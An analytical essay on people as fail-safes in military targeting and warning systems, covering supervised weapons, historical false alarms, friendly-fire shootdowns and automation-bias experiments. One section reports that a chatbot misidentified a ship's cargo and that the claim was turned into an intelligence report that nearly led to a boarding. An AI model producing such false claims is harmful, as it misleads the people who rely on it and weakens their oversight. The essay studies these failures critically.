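# Humans as Fail-Safes and Circuit Breakers in Military Decisions, and What Is Lost When Speed Removes Them

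## Fail-safes, circuit breakers and the human place in a military decision

Armed forces use sensors and computers to watch for attacks, pick out targets and, in some air-defence systems, fire. These machines make mistakes. Radar software may classify a friendly aircraft as a missile, or an early-warning network may raise a false alarm. In most such systems, a person stands somewhere between the machine's output and the use of force. One argument for keeping that person, based on safety rather than law or ethics, is that somebody who can pause an attack can catch a machine's error before it does damage, or at least before it does the same damage again. But pausing takes time. At machine speed, when actions and reactions come too fast for a person to judge each step, this protection disappears even if the person is still there.

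Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) sets out this claim at length. Scharre, a former infantryman then at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, assumed for the sake of argument that an automated weapon works lawfully under most conditions, and asked what happens when it fails. He gave the human supervisor a more modest role than the phrase "human control" suggests. The supervisor may learn of a failure only from the first wrong shot, but can then limit how many more follow.

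The terms come from engineering. A fail-safe puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. Air pressure in a train's brake pipe holds the brakes off, for example, so a burst pipe stops the train. In a fail-deadly design, a failure or a loss of contact triggers an attack. A blackmailer creates a similar arrangement by leaving the letters with a friend who will post them unless he telephones every Friday, since a broken telephone is enough to set it off. A circuit breaker interrupts a process that passes a set limit, so that people can look before it resumes. The one in a household fuse box cuts the power when too much current flows, but unlike the train brake, it relies on a person to come and unplug the faulty kettle before switching the power back on.

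### One engagement, step by step

The US counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM) protects bases with radars, a computer and a high-speed Gatling gun. An engagement has five steps. First, the radars detect an object in the air. Second, the computer tracks it by linking successive radar returns into a path. Third, software identifies it as an incoming round or something else, while also marking a "Do Not Engage Sector" around every friendly aircraft. The fourth step is the decision whether to shoot, and the fifth is firing the gun.

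The operator comes in at the fourth step. A C-RAM operator quoted by Scharre described the job as a last check that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator presses a button, and the system does the rest, including the aiming. According to *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, the gun can engage targets without supervision, but military doctrine requires an operator to press the button.

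That arrangement is a human in the loop, in which a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself unless a supervising person stops it. The human is out of the loop when no person can approve or stop an individual attack once the system is running, whether because there is no stop button or because there is no radio link to carry its signal. Even then, people wrote the targeting criteria and somebody chose to switch the weapon on.

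If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop does. An operator who faints or loses the link therefore leaves the second kind running, unless its designers have added a rule for lost contact. Scharre sorts such rules for uncrewed vehicles by how much they permit. Under a fail-safe rule, the vehicle attacks only targets that its controllers have already approved and may not use lethal force to defend itself. A fail-dangerous rule adds limited lethal self-defence, and a fail-deadly rule also lets the vehicle attack new targets that nobody has approved. He does not dismiss the fail-deadly rule, because it may sometimes expose friendly forces to less risk overall. He also stresses physical access, because a crew beside a malfunctioning weapon can disable it by hand, whereas a remote supervisor depends on software that the same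 fault or hack may also have disabled.

The value of a human check depends on the time available for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mortar round will land twenty seconds after the radar first detects it, and that the gun needs the last five to respond. The decision window, the time between a warning and the last moment at which a response would still work, is then fifteen seconds. If the operator needs ten seconds to check for aircraft, the verification time (the time needed to establish whether a warning is true) fits inside the window. If six rounds arrive together and the operator has to check them one after another, verification takes a minute and no longer fits. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have air-defence systems with a supervised mode for attacks of this kind. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) questions whether a person with a very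 short time to veto an attack really controls the weapon.

Scharre measures the stakes by "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long the correction takes. As a rough calculation, a weapon that makes *r* attacks a minute, has ammunition for *M* attacks and runs uncorrected for *t* minutes can make at most *r × t* wrong attacks, or *M* if that is smaller. Six attacks a minute for two minutes makes twelve. An attentive human in the loop keeps the number close to one, because the machine waits after every shot. A human on the loop limits it only if *t* is short, and with nobody on the loop the only limit is the ammunition. Identical weapons run identical software, so if fifty of them share the flaw, the number could be fifty times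 larger. Human errors tend not to be replicated in this way, and much of Scharre's case rests on that difference.

Official and academic sources use these labels differently. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon can be "autonomous" in American policy and still have a human on the loop. By contrast, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price count anyone able to intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including a supervisor with a stop button. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for routinely treating the competing terms as interchangeable.

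The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A human monitor is on the loop only if they can stop the action in time. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that leaves open which decisions are critical.

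### What the person is there to do

Scharre distinguishes three human roles that are lumped together as "control". The human may be an essential operator, without whom the weapon does not work properly; a moral agent, who judges whether destroying a target is worth the harm to others; or a fail-safe, who can step in when the weapon begins to fail or circumstances have changed.

On 17 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, two American F-15E aircraft targeted a mobile radar in Serbia with a bomb that a crew member steered by remote control, using an infrared camera in its nose. Twelve seconds from impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the bomb into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later clearly showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as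 a radar. By diverting the bomb, the crew member was at once operating the weapon, weighing a church against a radar, and stopping an attack that had gone wrong.

Technology separates these jobs. A satellite-guided bomb needs nobody to steer it, but a crew that can see the target and abort the attack could still serve as moral agent and fail-safe. On a commercial airliner, the autopilot does much of the flying and the pilots are there largely in case it fails. The moral and fail-safe roles are harder to separate. A moral agent judges whether the intended attack is acceptable, while a fail-safe checks whether the attack about to happen is the one people intended. Even a lawful and well-judged order to shoot down missiles does not protect a friendly pilot whose aircraft the software has labelled a missile.

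The argument about speed and machine error concerns only the human's role as a fail-safe. This is a small part of what people want from human control, and other writers divide up the human's roles differently. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that Crootof, Kaminski and Price list corrective, resilience, justificatory, dignitary and accountability roles, among others, and mention the power to stop the machine almost in passing. Someone who thinks that a machine should never choose to kill a person will not change their mind on learning that the machine rarely errs. Similarly, a human check that is useless as a fail-safe may still serve another of these roles.

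The argument for a human fail-safe is that people and machines fail in different situations. Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, calls machine intelligence "brittle": it can outperform people at a narrow task but fail badly outside the conditions its programmers allowed for, while people cope better with ambiguity. If software misidentifies one object in a thousand and an independent operator catches nine in ten of those errors, the error rate falls to one in ten thousand. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, undermines that independence and pushes the rate back towards one in a thousand. An operator who catches none of the errors adds only delay. People also introduce errors, as when an operator wrongly vetoes an interception and a rocket hits the base. The Pentagon's list of possible causes of weapon failure, which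 Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed, includes human error and faulty interaction between human and machine.

CNA (2018), an American research organisation, drew on recent battlefield operations to argue that concentrating human checks on the trigger pull will not adequately protect civilians. An operator at the fourth of the five steps inherits any errors from the first three and may have no way of seeing them.

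### A weapon, a firefight, a war

The checks discussed so far apply to a single weapon. The operator of one battery faces a question they can, at least in principle, answer from the screen, and a refusal takes effect at once.

A local exchange of fire is different because it has two sides. Suppose two warships in a strait each have automated defences. One fires at a drone, the other's software classifies the shot as an attack and returns fire, and the first ship responds in turn. A person on the first ship can stop only that ship's guns, and if the other ship keeps firing, the first may be sunk. Someone carefully checking each shot might even approve it, because by then the other ship really is shooting. The result can be inadvertent escalation, in which deliberate acts widen a conflict without anyone intending it.

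Political leaders and senior commanders are supposed to make the decision to go to war. The human check at this level is a person who declines to act on a warning until there is better evidence for it. A government can give up this check through pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine authority in advance to use force. A human still makes the decision in that case, but does so before knowing what the warning will look like.

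The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* similarly distinguishes tactical dangers, such as automated weapons killing their own side's troops faster than anyone can intervene, from instability between states, such as when weapons that are hard to detect seem to put an opponent's nuclear forces at risk. A safeguard against the first may not prevent the second. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first or fears that the other is about to. It depends on the forces and fears of both sides, so one side cannot secure it by supervising its own weapons well.

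### Where the comparison with finance comes from

Scharre brought the circuit breaker into this debate in April 2015, in the Defense One article *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He took the idea from the automatic trading halts that regulators introduced after the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010. He proposed that militaries could use "human circuit breakers" to halt an autonomous system that begins to fail, and "human firewalls" to protect against hacking. He also described a possible "flash war", in which automated systems start or escalate fighting by reacting to each other before people can intervene. He presented this as the worst case of a failure that "could, in theory" spiral out of control, and cited the crash as evidence that automated systems can fail in a similar way. But the crash involved trading software, and it is debatable how far that evidence applies to weapons.

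The comparison also uses "circuit breaker" for two different devices. In his 2016 report, Scharre likens the C-RAM operator to a market circuit breaker because the operator approves each engagement separately, which keeps a single error from leading to many. This kind of breaker acts on one machine, and the machine's owner can install it without anyone else's agreement. A trading halt is imposed on a whole market by an outside body, and everyone it covers has to stop, whether or not they want to. The operator of one battery cannot force the enemy to stop theirs.

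Scharre wrote in the same report that war has no arbiter to call "time out", so militaries would have to build their own fail-safes. Two years later, in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he repeated that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that markets have. James Johnson extended the point to international politics in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare* (2020), arguing that no overarching authority exists to enforce pre-programmed fail-safes on states under a shared set of rules. Without an authority that can bind and stop all sides, a navy that halts its own automated weapons in the middle of an exchange has no assurance that the other side's will halt too.

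## How human checks have stopped mistaken attacks

Much of the evidence that people can act as fail-safes comes from a few near misses in which someone correctly doubted a warning. The best known happened in a Soviet bunker in 1983.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the command post south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. These satellites monitored American missile fields for the hot exhaust of rocket engines. A siren went off, and the screen indicated that a missile had left the United States. Within minutes the system registered four more launches, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. The United States had not launched any missiles. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the software had mistaken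 it for rocket exhaust.

Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false. In interviews years later, he explained that his training had led him to expect an American first strike with hundreds of missiles, and he could not see why anybody would begin a nuclear war with five. He also knew that the satellite network was new and unreliable. Officers who looked at the satellite's images themselves could not find a missile, and the ground radars showed nothing.

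The lack of radar confirmation was only weak evidence that the alarm was false. A missile from the American interior takes roughly half an hour to reach Russia, and a ground radar can see it only after it rises above the horizon, well into the flight. Petrov decided in about five minutes, when the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain the alarm was false, and put the odds at about even.

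If Petrov had confirmed the warning, the Soviet leadership would have had perhaps twenty minutes to respond to an apparent attack. Relations with Washington were already at their worst in years, and three and a half weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. Most retellings understate how hard it is to know whether the leadership would have launched.

### An exercise tape and a faulty chip

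American officers had already faced a similar false alarm. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, runs the missile-warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November 1979, screens there showed a massive Soviet attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. The data came from an exercise scenario that had got into the live warning system.

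The attack on the screens had been scripted to look real, so Petrov's kind of doubt would not have helped. The officers on duty checked with the sites that operated the satellites and radars, and none of them was detecting a launch. They settled the matter in about six minutes. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, and the airborne command post meant for the president had left without him.

The second set of false alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980, had a different cause. NORAD's computers continuously sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A computer chip worth less than a dollar failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On the first night, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles from submarines, then many more, and bomber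 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the numbers changed erratically and differed from one command post to another, and NORAD's own screens showed no attack. Officers at NORAD could look at the sensor data before the fault affected it, while the other command posts received only the corrupted messages.

A missile from a submarine near the coast could have arrived in about ten minutes, leaving far less time to decide than a missile from Soviet territory. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, recounts in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996) that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 220 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was about to ring the president when a third call told him that the other warning systems showed nothing. Carter would have had between three and seven minutes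 to decide. Writers often attach this story to the November alarm, but the hour and the repeated 2s in the missile counts fit June 1980 better.

Without these checks, the next step would have been a conference call with President Carter, who would have had less time than his officers to judge whether the attack was real. Neither NORAD alarm got that far, and no computer in the chain had authority to launch anything. The precautions were themselves risky, because Soviet forces could in principle detect American aircraft taking off and bombers starting their engines. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the danger of such errors.

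### A real missile, fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, during maintenance. It flew for just under seven minutes, more than half of them over Pakistan, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. An Indian inquiry later blamed departures from standard procedure, and the air force dismissed three officers.

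Unlike Petrov's satellite or the NORAD screens, Pakistan's radars correctly detected a missile, which had crossed the border from India. The mistake would have been to conclude that India had attacked. To avoid it, somebody had to ask whether the event made sense as an act of war. There was only one missile and the two countries were not in a crisis, which suggested that it did not. Bloomberg reported that month, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something was amiss.

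The time available depended on the decision. Pakistan's air defences had less than four minutes to shoot the missile down once it entered Pakistani airspace, and they did not do so. The decision to retaliate had no such deadline. When nothing else followed the first missile, Pakistan's forces could strike back just as well the next morning as that evening, so they lost very little by waiting. That was fortunate, because India took two days to admit the accident publicly.

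If Pakistan had fired back, India would have known that its own launch was a mistake, which might have helped limit the escalation. But India would also have been hit by a missile, possibly one with a warhead. The two countries have fought several wars and both have nuclear weapons. Many more steps would have separated one exchange of missiles from a nuclear war, and nobody can say how far the two countries would have escalated.

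### The Chinese ship

The most recent of the four episodes took place in spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

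The claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. An analyst at Special Operations Command had queried it using intelligence about the ship's manifest, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. The chatbot combined classified intercepts with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. This added no evidence, but it made the finding look like a document that professionals had checked. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

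An armed team was preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence behind the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had been wrong about the cargo. They called off the operation before anyone reached the ship, which sailed on.

The officials had no special knowledge of the cargo at first and were relying on the same false report as everybody else, but they could ask where the claim had come from. They also had more time than Petrov or the NORAD officers, because a cargo ship is slow and the deadline was the start of an operation that the Americans had scheduled and could postpone. At almost any point after the report appeared, there would have been time to verify it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some intelligence officials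 blamed the rapid adoption of AI for pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. One of CNN's sources said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," a remark that Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* repeats.

The next step would probably have been an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on a false pretext. According to The Maritime Executive, this would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which seems the least that would have followed. The boarding party might have discovered the mistake when it inspected the cargo, but the boarding itself would already have angered China. Whether shots would have followed would have depended on how the crew and the Chinese government reacted. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one anonymous source.

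The whole account rests on four unnamed people, not all of whom vouched for every part of it. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN text that attributes the boarding preparations to two of them, and the aircraft to one of those two and another of the four. The many later press reports add little support because they repeat CNN. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based source of the underlying intelligence, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

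Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter relies on public reporting about the episode, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. The story is specific and plausible, and nobody in the coverage denies it, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the NORAD alarms, which government auditors and a Senate inquiry examined at the time.

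### What the successful checks had in common

In each case somebody had, or looked for, evidence that did not come from the source of the error. This worked best at NORAD, where the satellites and radars were independent of both the exercise data and the faulty chip. In 2026 the officials looked at the raw intelligence behind the finished report.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a second sensor can change the odds that an alarm is false. Suppose a real attack comes once in a thousand years, and the warning system always detects it but also raises a convincing false alarm once a year. When the alarm sounds, the odds are about a thousand to one that it is false. Suppose also that a second, independent sensor detects 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly shows an attack in one out of a hundred false alarms. If it shows an attack too, the odds that the alarm is false fall to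 about ten to one. If it shows nothing, they rise to about twenty thousand to one.

The calculation also shows when a second source is worthless. Petrov's radars could not yet have detected a missile, so the lack of a radar detection should not have changed the odds. In the case of the ship, a commander who took the analyst's report as confirmation of the chatbot's answer would have counted the same evidence twice. The starting figure of a thousand to one applies to an ordinary night. In a severe crisis a real attack is more likely, so the same alarm is more credible, and the people reading it are also at their most frightened.

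The people involved also had some idea of what a real attack would look like. Petrov relied heavily on his, and the Pakistani officers who noticed that something was wrong about a single missile seem to have done the same. This kind of judgement is hard to get from a sensor because it concerns what an enemy would want to do. It can also be wrong, since an attacker who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small salvos could have begun with one, aimed at the leadership in Moscow. In November 1979 the attack shown on the screens matched expectations perfectly, and the officers would have believed it if they had asked only whether it looked real.

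Finally, they were able or allowed to wait. NORAD's procedures required officers to confer before raising the alarm any further, so they could doubt what the screen showed without breaking a rule. Pakistan could wait because it had suffered so little damage. Petrov was in a harder position. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He thought it was lucky that he was on duty. If he was right about his colleagues, the Soviet Union could not count on the officer on duty to question a warning. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log.

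### How far the record supports the inference

Petrov's case does not show that a machine in his seat would have attacked, for at least two reasons. He did not control any missiles; his job was to report what the satellites showed and say whether he believed it. The General Staff also did not depend on him to learn of the reported launches. David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the Washington Post in 1999, wrote that the rapid series of launches had already sent an alert to General Staff headquarters automatically. Petrov telephoned to tell the people there how to interpret it.

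Those people might have waited for the radars anyway. When an American group honoured Petrov in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that neither country could decide to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has tested the claim, but it makes the popular description of Petrov as the man who saved the world too strong. It is safer to say that he kept a mistaken confirmation out of a process in which other people still had to make the decision, at a time when their judgement could not be relied on.

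In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do. He is right, so the result would have depended on the rule they gave it. A machine with orders to launch on any high-reliability satellite warning would have launched in September 1983. If the rule had also required radar confirmation, the machine would have held fire, and more dependably than a tired officer. If its designers had copied Petrov's own reasoning and told it to ignore attacks of five missiles or fewer, it would also have held fire, but the same rule would not have screened out the exercise data that caused the false alarm of 1979.

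The accident of 2022 is a better argument for human judgement, because more reliable sensors would not have solved the problem. A rule to answer every missile from India with a missile would have triggered a launch. Requiring two independent radars to agree would not have prevented it, since both would have seen the missile. The ship episode does not fit this comparison, because no machine had authority to board anything. The AI produced a false statement, and people acted on it, perhaps out of automation bias, until other people stopped them. The episode shows that a human check can work, but the first person to handle the error, the analyst, made it more convincing.

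The record is also distorted because successful catches are more likely to be written about than harmful delays. If an officer hesitates over a genuine rocket attack and the interceptor fires two seconds late, any resulting harm is recorded as damage done by the enemy. Even the alarms that people remember are a tiny and unusual share of all alarms. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the NORAD incidents in 1980, counted more than 3,700 occasions in eighteen months on which warning officers had conferred about a signal. About 150 of these were serious enough for the officers to assess whether an attack might be under way. Most of this was routine work by people following a procedure, and it is perhaps better evidence than the Petrov story that human checks can be made dependable.

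These cases cannot show how often people would make the opposite error and dismiss a true warning. No country has launched a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union or the United States, so every warning of such an attack has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all would have been right every time. In conventional war, people have dismissed true warnings. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American soldiers at a radar station in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. The officer who took their call, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, knew that a flight of American bombers was due from California and saw no reason to expect an attack. He reasonably assumed the aircraft were the bombers and told the soldiers not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, and they reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

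## When human review fails to catch the error

Tyler missed a real threat. The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The data in front of them was mostly accurate, but they believed something that contradicted it.

### The airliner on the Vincennes's screens

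The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a ship's radars, computers and missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The aircraft was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the sailors misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, which hit the aircraft nine miles away, about seven minutes after take-off. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said that three minutes and forty seconds passed between Rogers first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

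The crew also remembered a military identification code. Aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers an electronic challenge with a code, as part of a system that armed forces call identification friend or foe (IFF). According to the fact-checking site Snopes, every console had shown Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, and none had shown the Mode II code that the crew recalled. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. This goes a little too far, since a military aircraft could also have sent a Mode III reply, and the steady climb was better evidence that the aircraft was civilian.

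The ship's crew called the aircraft seven times on two emergency frequencies and took its silence as a sign that it was hostile. They never tried the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot was most likely to answer.

Several things pushed the crew towards the wrong reading. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read successive figures off a smaller display and work out whether they were rising. Even after the engagement, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the official investigation contradicted him on each point.

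None of this was automation bias. The crew discounted what the machine showed because they expected an attack. Petrov's expectations had served him better.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

In the Patriot cases, the software made the first mistake. Patriot is the US Army's mobile air-defence missile system. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men aboard. The battery's screen had shown the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the crew had followed their self-defence rules of engagement.

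FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed to the two airmen to be working. The missile battery challenged the aircraft and got no reply. An enemy missile would not have replied either, so the battery's crew could not tell whether they were looking at a friendly aircraft or a missile.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The longer figure is more plausible, because the interceptor's own flight would have used up much of the ten seconds. Even a minute may not have helped, because a person who applies the software's criteria to the software's track will nearly always agree with its classification. The crew had criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and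 a rule for responding to one, and they fired because the track met the criteria.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017). On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

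The new step was supposed to give a person the final say over every launch, but the officer who carried it out either did not know or had forgotten that it was the final step. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven missile engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft.

### Similar machines, different training

Patriot and Aegis offer their crews nearly the same choices, from identifying each track by hand to firing automatically with a human on the loop. Kahn and colleagues compare them to show how much depends on the organisation operating the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics found that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' trust in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at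 a track that the software had misidentified.

The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy warned them that the IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get more aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. Despite this warning, it instructed them in the same passage to assume that the contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came. The Navy was still teaching this three years after the Vincennes shootdown, and it is close to the reasoning that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

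The comparison is limited because a cruiser has far more people to spare for checking than a Patriot battery, and a battery facing ballistic missiles usually has less time. Accidents have also been too few to show how many the Navy's approach prevents. Still, the comparison shows that two services can buy similar equipment, put a person at the same point in the process, and get very different amounts of scrutiny from that person.

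Hawley is less hopeful about training than most people who cite him. He warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, and he thinks that people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 2003 the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and added similar incidents to their exercises, but it did not lengthen the training much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that operational tests still produced errors like those of 2003, particularly when events did not follow the script.

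### What experiments have measured

Accident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often reviewers catch a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure how readily people defer to a machine. They tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each.

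After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either having completed extensive testing and training or still undergoing it. They randomly varied the source, the description and the correctness of the advice, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, they gave no advice.

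Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But a change of answer can be right or wrong, so these figures measure deference to good and bad advice alike. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so most of them had very little judgement of their own to set against the advice.

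In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They call the results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to determine the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the algorithm was right. In trials where it was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjustment for differences between the groups.

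Whether the adviser was well tested also mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it was and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public barely distinguished between the two.

This is encouraging, though it is unclear how far it carries over to a command post. The cadets were student volunteers and were not under fire. They answered three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. They were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's 52, although the gap in deference remained when the researchers allowed for this. The measure also misses some failures. It counts only cadets who switched their answer, so it leaves out those who misidentified an aircraft and then received matching wrong advice, even though a real attack would have gone ahead.

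### Twenty seconds a name

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli forces in Gaza had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers, who put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent. One said he had spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

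The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. In a footnote to the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues also say the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the strikes to the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. Neither side has published records of how long the reviews took.

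If Abraham's sources are right, the check was close to useless. Looking at a target's sex might reveal that the system had picked out a woman by mistake, but not that it had picked out a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name. The reviewers were also not rushed by an incoming missile, as a Patriot crew is. Twenty analysts working forty hours a week could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 names and finish in about eight weeks.

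If the explanation in the footnote is right, more time might not have helped either, because even a careful analyst will let many errors through when applying a standard that tolerates them.

### How many errors get past the reviewer

A short calculation shows how much depends on what reviewers leave unread. Suppose that a share *a* of a system's outputs is wrong. Staff approve a share *c* of all outputs without reading them and read the rest, and a reader misses a share *h* of the errors. An error can then pass because nobody read it, which happens to *a × c* of all outputs, or because somebody read it and missed it, which happens to *a × (1 − c) × h*. The total is

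*a*[*c* + (1 − *c*)*h*].

Suppose, using invented values, that the machine errs in 1 per cent of its outputs (*a* = 0.01) and staff miss 10 per cent of the errors in the outputs they read (*h* = 0.1). If staff read everything, errors get through in one output in a thousand. If they approve 80 per cent unread, errors get through in about eight in a thousand (0.0082), compared with ten if the machine worked alone. In both cases, an official could truthfully say that a person approves every target.

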